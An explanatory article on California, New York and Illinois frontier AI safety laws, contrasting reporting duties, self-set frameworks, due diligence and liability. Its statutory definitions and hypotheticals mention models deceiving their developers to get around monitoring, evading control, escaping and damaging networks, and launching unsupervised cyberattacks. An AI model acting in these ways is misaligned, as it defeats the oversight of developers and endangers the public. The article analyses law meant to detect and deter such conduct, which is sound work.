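# Reporting duties and due diligence duties in frontier AI safety law

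## What do frontier AI disclosure laws ask of developers?

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the government. They also forbid false statements about that risk. Three American states have passed such laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions word for word, so a description of California's law also applies to the other two, with some exceptions.

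### Which models and companies the laws cover

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training to adjust the model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. Few companies can pay for this. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as companies it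 covers.

SB 53 uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for a model's ability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) justifies this by arguing that AI has progressed mostly because developers have put more resources into training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally those that took the most computation. The proxy is rough, because a capable model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, counted the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 among the frontier models of March 2025 and observed that R1 showed how far the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen. SB 53 addresses this problem only partly. The state's Department of Technology must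 recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature has to make any change.

A company's duties under SB 53 depend largely on its revenue. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, meaning one above the law's computing threshold, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill's sponsors had proposed $100 million but raised the figure to meet objections. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, but smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each release and notify the state of incidents.

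### What catastrophic risk means in law

The laws leave aside most of what can go wrong with AI. Their subject is catastrophic risk, and the definition joins a test of size to a test of cause. On size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On cause, the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

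- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law requires both tests to be met, but summaries sometimes obscure this. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure alongside the three kinds of conduct, as if any one of the four were enough.

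Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A developer need not count risk from information available in much the same form without a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. It also need not count harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" probably exclude a lot too. If a model helped fraudsters take $2,000 each from a million people in separate conversations, the losses would total $2 billion, but the law would arguably not treat them as a catastrophe. A hacking campaign in which people directed the model at every step would also seem to fall outside the definition, however large the losses.

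The evidence for the remaining dangers was thin when lawmakers wrote the definition. Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review, separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from harms with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Almost all the harms in the statutory definition belong to the second group. This partly explains why the states chose disclosure, since they wanted to learn more before deciding on anything stricter. The evidence has since grown. In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point to models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

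### The four disclosures and their readers

The central document is the **frontier AI framework**, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy). The company must publish the framework on its website and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company largely chooses the contents, since, as the Assembly committee noted, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, but it must follow the framework it has written.

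A developer must also publish a **transparency report** whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. In all three states, a company can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those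 concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The public does not see the other two disclosures. One is the report of a **critical safety incident**, which every frontier developer owes to the state. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
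- a developer loses control of a model and the loss causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these incidents can arise before anyone is hurt. In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of a reportable incident, but lawmakers later narrowed the list. SB 53 now requires a developer to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

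The remaining disclosure concerns **internal use**. A company can use a model for its own code and research long before releasing it to customers. This does not count as deployment, so it requires no transparency report. Large frontier developers must instead send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but under the final version, state officials receive them in confidence, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

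The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the California text differ most in how they handle these confidential documents.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
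| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
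| State's annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |

Members of the public can report an incident too, but they cannot obtain the reports that companies file, because California exempts those reports from its public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor will receive the reports, possibly with redactions where companies claim trade secrets. Everyone else will have to rely on the annual summary, in which the state pools the incidents and removes the names.

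### From voluntary promises to three state laws

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish how they would manage severe risks from their models. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators acknowledged this practice but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* made a similar case for the bill, saying it would require developers to follow the safety policies that some had seemed to ignore.

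The law's design came from a study that Newsom commissioned in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made large developers liable for harm. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study of how the state should govern the technology. The resulting California Report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It warned that governments that act early may entrench useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. To address this dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues proposed policy that generates evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". They argued that the state should draw on developers' expertise, since developers know their models best, but should not have to take their word.

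The report's historical cases explain the second half of the motto. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and the energy industry documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They drew the lesson that outsiders need a way to check what an industry reports about its own dangers, and their recommendations follow from it:

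- requirements to publish information about safety and security practices, testing before release, sources of data and effects after release;
- evaluation by third parties, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- a system for reporting harmful events once models are in use;
- thresholds that the state can revise as the technology changes.

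California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, follows this list closely on publication, incident reporting and whistleblowers. It is weaker on verification because it gives outside researchers no legal protection, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before the final vote.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but she had negotiated changes that lawmakers still had to enact. According to Mondaq (2026), she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It replaced the earlier text with one built on California's definitions and thresholds. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although OpenAI had lobbied against California's. Only five senators voted against the Illinois bill. An OpenAI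 representative told Illinois senators that matching state laws could set a national direction while Congress had yet to act.

The Illinois law starts in stages. Under the statute, the requirements for a framework and an annual independent audit begin on January 1, 2028, and the rest of the act begins on January 1, 2027. WTOP reported the 2028 date for the whole act. Neither of the other states requires an independent audit. During 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. This gap should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

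### A penalty is different from liability

A developer that promises in its framework to test for biological-weapons knowledge before every release breaks the law if it releases a model without that test, even if nobody comes to harm. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is paid to the state and can reach $1 million in California.

If a developer runs every test it promised, publishes the results truthfully, and reports on time when someone uses its model to make a weapon that kills sixty people, it may have broken no rule in any of the three statutes. The statutes also create no liability for harm, which is an obligation to pay the people one has injured, so they give the bereaved families no claim for compensation. The families would have to rely on older law, such as the law of negligence, which lets people recover damages from someone who failed to take reasonable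 care. The three statutes leave such claims as they were, and the New York and Illinois statutes state expressly that they create no new right for private parties to sue. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, ended one message with the words "No liability" when he announced a revised SB 53 in 2025.

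Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who worked on the Illinois bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law they enacted is mainly about disclosure. Its supporters expect developers to take better precautions if they must describe them publicly and face a penalty for lying about them or abandoning them. The value of all three statutes depends on whether this can work when the law adds no new obligation to pay for the harm that poor precautions cause.

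## How does a duty to report differ from a duty of due diligence?

A reporting duty requires a company to state certain facts truthfully and on time, while a due diligence duty requires it to take reasonable steps to find, prevent and reduce harm. A company can meet either duty while failing the other. For example, a chemical plant that accurately reports the same leak every month and never repairs the pipe meets its reporting duty but fails its due diligence duty. If the plant instead repairs the pipe within the hour but conceals the leak, it breaks its reporting duty, though it may have met its due diligence duty. The table compares the two duties for a company in any industry.

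| | Reporting duty | Due diligence duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the company owes | Accurate information by a deadline | Reasonable steps against a particular kind of harm |
| To whom | The readers the law names, such as an agency, investors or the public | The people its activities could hurt, though the law may let only a regulator enforce it |
| Standard | Truth, completeness and punctuality | What a careful company would do in the same position |
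| Breach | Silence, lateness or falsehood | Inadequate steps, whatever the company published |
| What an enforcer must prove | That a statement was missing, late or untrue | What the risk was, what steps were open to the company, and that it fell short of them |
| Usual remedy | An order to publish or correct, and a fine | An order to take the missing steps, a fine, and compensation if the law provides for it |

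Neither duty depends on anyone getting hurt. A regulator can act on a false report or on a missing precaution before an accident happens.

A legislature can enact either a duty of care or liability for harm without the other, though people debating AI often treat them as the same thing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), since amended, imposes due diligence on large companies. Article 1 of the original text lists the companies' obligations in one paragraph and liability for violating them in the next. A state could require AI developers to take reasonable precautions, let only its attorney general enforce the rule, and give injured people no new legal claim.

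### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

Lawyers also sort duties by what counts as fulfilling them. An obligation of result requires a stated outcome, so a seller who promises delivery by Friday breaks the promise if nothing arrives. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which requires acting in a certain way. A surgeon, for example, must operate with proper skill but does not promise that the patient will recover.

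The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applies this distinction. It is an advisory opinion about governments and places no duties on companies, but its reasoning applies well to them. Under the Paris Agreement, each country must prepare a national climate plan, communicate it, and pursue measures at home to achieve it. The Court classed preparing and communicating the plan as an obligation of result, so a country that files nothing is in breach. It classed pursuing the measures as an obligation of conduct, so a country must make its best efforts, using measures reasonably capable of reaching its target, but missing the target is not in itself a breach.

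On the same reasoning, a company's reporting duty is an obligation of result. It is easy to check because the company either has published an accurate report or has not. But the required result is only a document, so every company in an industry could fully comply without making any product safer. A due diligence duty aims to prevent the harm itself, but it requires only effort. The Court refused to treat either type of duty as inherently more burdensome.

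The line between the two types of duty is not perfectly sharp, as the Court also acknowledged. In New York and Illinois, for example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident can start when a developer has facts pointing to one, so the developer cannot delay the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred. This duty to report therefore includes some obligation to pay attention.

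A common complaint about due diligence is that nobody can say in advance what it requires. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a legal commentary on the climate opinion, notes that lawyers long considered the standard subjective and a matter of discretion. Three international courts have now rejected that view. They hold that judges should assess diligence objectively, and they have listed factors for doing so, including:

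- the scientific and technical information available;
- relevant international rules and standards;
- the party's capabilities;
- the risk of harm and its urgency;
- whether the party assessed the risk beforehand.

The International Court of Justice held that the standard of due diligence becomes more demanding as the possible harm becomes more probable and serious. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer whose tests show a model helping to design a pathogen must take far more precautions than one whose tests show no such thing. The standard also rises with knowledge, so a safeguard that only a few researchers had heard of in 2024 could be the minimum a court would accept in 2027. This is an advantage in AI because the legislature does not have to rewrite the statute each time the technology changes. The disadvantage is that a company cannot look up in the statute exactly what it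 has to do, and it may learn that it did too little only when a regulator or judge disagrees.

According to the commentary, due diligence is a measure of how well someone has performed another obligation, such as the obligation to prevent pollution, and not a duty on its own. A statute that only told AI developers to "exercise due diligence" would therefore be close to meaningless. It would also have to name the harm they must guard against, as the three state laws do when they define catastrophic risk.

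### Reporting as the last of four steps

The best-known account of due diligence for companies comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie developed them as a representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The principles are not binding law, but they describe conduct that society expects of every business. Their commentary distinguishes this responsibility from legal liability, which national law defines.

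Under the Guiding Principles, a company should have a process to "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" its effects on human rights. The process has four steps:

1. **Assess.** The company looks for harm that it causes or might cause, drawing on expert advice and consulting the people who could be affected. It repeats the assessment before major decisions, such as launching a product.
2. **Act.** It gives someone responsibility for each problem, provides a budget, and takes appropriate action to stop or prevent the harm.
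3. **Track.** It checks whether the action worked, using suitable indicators and feedback from outside the company as well as inside.
4. **Communicate.** It tells outsiders what it has done, and reports formally if its operations carry a risk of severe harm.

An AI developer doing due diligence would test whether a model can help attackers, add safeguards or delay the release if it can, monitor whether the safeguards work once customers have the model, and publish an account of all this. A duty to report covers only the last step. A developer that had tested little and changed nothing could comply by reporting that truthfully.

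Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that few companies would want to publish such an account, so a duty to report may lead them to do the earlier work as well. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a duty to report alone leaves the earlier steps legally optional. The fourth step in the Guiding Principles also calls for more than many reporting laws do, because a company must provide enough information for an outsider to evaluate whether its response was adequate. A developer's statement that it "conducted extensive testing" does not provide that information.

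European law has both kinds of duty. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) contrasts two EU directives. One requires large companies to disclose their environmental effects. The other, the due diligence directive, also requires them to identify, prevent and mitigate those effects.

The term "due diligence" has a second meaning that can cause trouble in drafting. When one company buys another, due diligence is the investigation the buyer makes to protect itself. Human rights lawyers use the term for a standard of conduct that protects other people. According to Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, the Guiding Principles use both meanings without explaining how they fit together. The difference would be considerable in an AI statute, because a company can satisfy a duty to run a risk assessment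 process by running a poor one, but can satisfy a duty to take reasonable care only if its precautions were good enough.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argued that due diligence should matter only when somebody else does the harm, and that a company that infringes people's rights by its own actions should provide a remedy however careful it was. A response, *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles: A Reply*, rejected this reading as inconsistent with the Guiding Principles. According to the Principles' own commentary, due diligence should help a company answer legal claims, but the company should not assume that diligence will "automatically and fully absolve" it.

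This dispute would be hard to resolve for AI. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the criminal is clearly a third party, and it makes sense to ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent misuse. If a model escapes its developer's control and damages a computer network without anyone directing it, the harm looks much more like something the developer itself caused. On Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's view, the developer would then owe a remedy even if it had been careful.

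### Negligence and strict liability

Due diligence and the law of negligence both derive from Roman law, which made people liable for accidental harm if they had not behaved as a *diligens paterfamilias*, roughly a prudent head of household, would have done. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale explain that this was an external test, which compared a person's conduct with what could be expected of a prudent person in the same circumstances, so good intentions were no defence. The same idea became the "reasonable man" of English law, and it underlies the tort of negligence in many countries.

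A statutory due diligence duty still differs from negligence in what must be proved. Someone suing for negligence must generally prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A regulator enforcing a due diligence duty has to prove only the duty and the breach. It could therefore act against a developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards even if nobody had yet misused the model. A private person could not sue for negligence at that point, because there would be no injury to compensate. Causation is also likely to be the hardest part of a negligence claim about AI, since a victim may have to show that an attacker would have failed without the model's help, which a regulator enforcing a due diligence duty would not have to show.

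Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm even if it took every sensible precaution. In 1990, the arbitration tribunal in *Asian Agricultural Products v. Sri Lanka* considered whether a government's obligation to protect foreign-owned property was this strict. It held that the government had to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, but did not have an absolute obligation to guarantee that the investor suffered no damage, which would have made it liable for any that occurred.

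Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to be careful, because each accident costs it money, but it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. The company pays only if harm occurs, however careful or careless it was. Strict liability also gives it little incentive to prevent a disaster too large for it to pay for. A due diligence duty can force a company to take precautions in advance, but it does not itself compensate people who are hurt despite reasonable precautions.

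### Why a self-set standard is a separate category

Some laws require a company to write its own safety rules and follow them. Such rules are a self-set standard, and California's frontier AI framework is one example.

A duty to follow a self-set standard goes further than a reporting duty because a company can breach it while telling the truth. If a developer skips a test that its framework promises and openly says so, it has reported accurately but has still broken the law.

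A duty to follow a standard the company wrote itself is weaker than a due diligence duty, because nobody else decides whether the standard is good enough. Since Roman times, diligence has been judged by a standard set by someone other than the person it binds. With a self-set standard, the enforcer compares what the company did with what it wrote. This is relatively simple if the document is specific, and a regulator may not need to prove what safety science currently supports. But if the document is lax, the company's legal duty is lax too.

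SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own written framework. If the framework says the developer will not release a model that fails a given test, the developer is legally bound by that promise. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of SB 53, objects that the statute does not define an adequate risk assessment and does not prohibit the release of a model that fails the developer's own evaluations. The first objection is correct, but the second overlooks the duty to follow the framework. Although that duty regulates conduct, it is not a duty of care, because the developer could have written a weaker promise.

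National climate plans offer a close comparison, because each government writes its own. The International Court of Justice held that each plan must be more demanding than the one before, reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and be capable of contributing adequately to the agreed temperature goal. It rejected some governments' argument that they alone could decide the contents because they write the plans. The Court reasoned in part that the treaty's transparency rules would be meaningless if governments had unlimited discretion over what they were being transparent about.

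The same argument would be harder to win for AI frameworks. The Court relied on treaty language that calls for progression and the highest possible ambition, and on a numerical goal that the plans must meet collectively. A statute that only lists the subjects a framework must cover gives a judge much less basis for deciding whether the framework is good enough. A legislature that wanted to close this gap could require frameworks to be adequate to the risk, or forbid companies to weaken them without good reason. An adequacy requirement would bring the duty very close to due diligence, because someone outside the company would again be judging the framework's content.

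A self-set standard can also be strict in one respect and loose in another. A government has limited freedom in choosing its climate target but only has to make its best efforts to reach it. A company under a pure self-set standard has wide freedom in choosing its rules but must then follow them.

### One case under four rules

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release. In most trials, the model finds previously unknown flaws in hospital software and writes working code to exploit them. But the developer's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model can shut down a national power grid without human help. This model cannot, so the developer adds no safeguards. It publishes the test results accurately and releases the model. Three months later, criminals use the model to disable the computers of several hospitals, and patients die.

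In a second version, the developer makes the same decisions but reports that its tests found no significant hacking ability. Nobody misuses the model and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | True report, people harmed | False report, nobody harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | No breach. The developer disclosed what it knew. | Breach on the day it publishes the report. It faces a penalty. |
| Self-set standard | No breach. The model stayed below the developer's own threshold. | No breach of the threshold rule. If the framework also promised accurate reporting, the developer has broken that promise. |
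| Due diligence duty | Probably a breach, because it knew of a serious danger and added no safeguards. It faces a penalty, and pays compensation if the law provides for it. | Probably a breach for the same reason. The lack of harm is no defence, though it may reduce the penalty. |
| Strict liability | It pays for the harm, if the rule covers crimes committed by users and the victims can show that the model contributed. | It pays nothing. |

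The word "probably" is needed because the developer could argue in its defence that other models already offered the same help, that restrictions would have obstructed security researchers who repair such flaws, or that its threshold resembled those of its competitors. A regulator would answer that the developer's own tests had revealed the danger, and that it could have checked customers' identities before giving them access to the model's hacking abilities. The outcome would depend on the details, but a court would have to decide whether releasing the model in that state was reasonable, which it would not have to do under a reporting duty or a self-set standard.

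If the developer had added excellent safeguards but lied about its test results, it would have breached the reporting duty but not a due diligence duty, unless that duty also required honest communication. If it had released the model despite a strict threshold in its own framework, it would have breached that self-set standard as soon as it released the model, even if it had reported honestly and no one had been harmed. A competitor with a lax threshold could release an identical model with the same safeguards and commit no breach, because it had promised less.

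## Do the American state laws stop at disclosure?

The American state laws go slightly beyond disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, so a company can break the law by departing from that framework even if everything it has published is true. None of the three laws requires the framework to be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The table sorts the main duties in SB 53, using the full text that AGORA reproduces.

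| What SB 53 requires | Who owes it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework covering ten topics | Large frontier developers | Reporting |
| Implement the framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Self-set standard |
| Review the framework every year | Large frontier developers | Procedure, with no required outcome |
| Publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Reporting |
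| Publish a transparency report with each release | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | Reporting |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Reporting |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Reporting |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Reporting |
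| Do not punish safety staff who report dangers or violations | All frontier developers | Conduct towards employees |
| Take due care in developing and releasing models | Nobody | None, because it appears only in the Legislature's findings |

The civil penalty in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but the state would need another statute to fine it.

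### What the duty to comply binds

The duty to follow the framework comes from a single clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. If the clause required developers only to write and publish a framework, it would be an ordinary reporting duty, and a company could meet it without following the framework.

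The other two verbs, "implement" and "comply with", prevent this. To implement a framework, a company has to put its processes in place. For example, if the framework provides for a safety board that reviews every release, the company has to set up the board and appoint its members. To comply with the framework, the company has to use those processes each time, so releasing a model without the board's review would be a violation. The penalty clause supports this reading, because it lists a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" separately from missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents.

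SB 53 allows a company's framework to contain both specific promises and broad discretion, so how much the framework binds the company depends on its wording. A promise to run a particular test before every release is easy to enforce, since the company either ran the test or did not. A framework that lets executives release a model whenever they judge that the benefits outweigh the risks requires little more than that judgment.

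### The ten topics

The clause lists ten topics, and the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of them:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
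5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that it carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use.

The list determines what a framework discusses, but the company chooses the level of safety. One developer might set its biological threshold at a model that can help a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and another at a model that can design a new pathogen without human help. The second developer could release far more dangerous models before its safeguards applied, yet both frameworks would cover thresholds. The fourth topic comes closest to a standard of care because it mentions the "adequacy" of safeguards. But the developer reviews their adequacy itself, and the law only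 requires it to describe how it does so.

The sixth topic is how the developer decides when a modification to a model is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model but does not define the phrase, so developers have some control over this separate duty. A company that set a high threshold could update a model many times without publishing a new report.

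SB 53 is better read as requiring a developer to have some process for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, although the process can be weak. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no protocols would not fit that definition. On this reading, a developer could not comply by writing that it does nothing about any of the ten topics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave some support to the opposite reading when it said the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A developer might still comply if it truthfully wrote that it uses no outside evaluators, since the definition does not mention them.

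### Changing the framework

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate", so a company that decides after its review to change nothing has complied. The law has no equivalent of the rule that each national climate plan must be more demanding than the last.

A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be persuasive, and no agency can reject the change.

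Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that fails a test of whether its developer can control it, and a new model fails. The company could delete the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new framework and its reasons for the change several weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report by Tuesday summarizing its risk assessments and their results, so outsiders should at least learn about the failed test. Until it published the new framework, the company also could not claim to be following the old one still on its website, because that would be a false statement.

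The attorney general could argue that the old rule stayed in force until the company published its replacement, since the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. The company would reply that the 30-day period for publishing a change only makes sense if the change can take effect before publication. The wording of SB 53 slightly favors the company, though a court might not want to let a developer escape a promise by secretly deleting it the day before breaking it.

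Another exception is that a developer's contract with a federal body prevails over SB 53 where the two strictly conflict. If a company promised in its framework never to supply a model without certain safeguards, and then signed a military contract that required it to remove them, it could argue that the contract overrides the promise.

### Redactions

A company must still keep a promise that it redacts from its published framework, but fewer people can check whether it does. Suppose a framework commits the company to delaying a release if testers break through its safeguards more than a certain number of times, and the company redacts the number for security reasons. The company must still delay the release if testers exceed that number, but the public could not tell whether it had complied.

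SB 53 permits only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with other law. A document redacted merely to avoid embarrassment would therefore not comply, but proving this would require someone outside the company to see the original. SB 53 requires the company to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not entitle any state agency to ask for it, so the attorney general would have to rely on investigative powers from other laws.

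### False statements and good faith

The ban on false statements has two parts. No frontier developer of any size may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. Neither part mentions the documents that the law requires, so on its face the ban extends to blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators. The word "misleading" also covers some statements that are literally true, such as an announcement that a model passed nine safety tests that omits that the model failed a tenth.

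The Assembly committee lists the good-faith exception among the late amendments to the bill. The exception applies only if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely declares a model safe without looking at the test results would meet only the first condition.

This exception holds a developer to an outside standard of reasonableness, as a due diligence duty would. But the standard applies to what the developer says about risk, so the developer can meet it without reducing the risk. A developer that does not know whether its model could help someone build a weapon can comply by saying so.

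### The finding on due care

In section 1(p) of SB 53, the Legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This standard of care closely resembles the international standard of due diligence.

No operative clause requires this care. The sentence is among the findings at the start of the act, while the duties are in the chapter that section 2 adds to the Business and Professions Code. A developer whose carelessness broke none of those duties would face no penalty under SB 53. Legislators seem to have known this, since the finding contrasts the transparency they were creating with the care on which safety would still depend.

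The finding might matter in court in other ways. SB 53 directs judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which judges usually look for in a statute's findings. But the stated intent is transparency, so this would help an attorney general more in a case over a vague framework than in one over a reckless release. The finding could be more useful to someone suing for negligence, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact. If a developer argued that complying with SB 53 showed it had been careful enough, the plaintiff could reply that the Legislature itself thought compliance was not sufficient for safety. A judge would not have to accept this argument.

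New York's legislature copied the finding almost word for word. Illinois's act has no findings at all.

### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

The Assembly committee's analysis, written for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists thirteen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opposition. The latest amendments were six days old, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The change that most affected incident reporting limited certain categories of critical safety incident to incidents that "actually result in harm".

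Under the final definition, only the category for a model that deceives its developer can apply before any harm has occurred. The effect is easiest to see in examples:

- A developer discovers that its model has helped a terrorist group design a pathogen, which the group has not yet released. No report appears to be due, because no harm has resulted.
- A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $300 million worth of data without injuring anyone. The category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the damage is well below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so probably no report is due unless the model also deceived its developer.
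- The same model disables a hospital's computers and one patient dies. The developer must report this within 15 days.

The duty to warn an authority within 24 hours does not clearly fill the gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so an event must already meet the definition of such an incident. In the pathogen example, the danger is urgent, but on a literal reading SB 53 would not require the developer to call the police. The Assembly committee seems to have assumed otherwise, since it gave the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an incident that developers must report to law enforcement. A court might agree by reading "harm" broadly. Most companies would surely call the police anyway.

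The committee also wrote that the reporting system should let people identify and mitigate potential harms before they become catastrophes. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that usually requires the harm to have happened. In aviation, by comparison, near misses are valuable because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting rules. Under the broader definition, the theft of model weights counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, even if no one is injured. This does not widen what companies must report, because the definition serves mainly to identify which employees the law protects. An employee whose job is to prevent the theft of weights could therefore be legally protected when warning the attorney general about a theft that the company has no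 duty to report.

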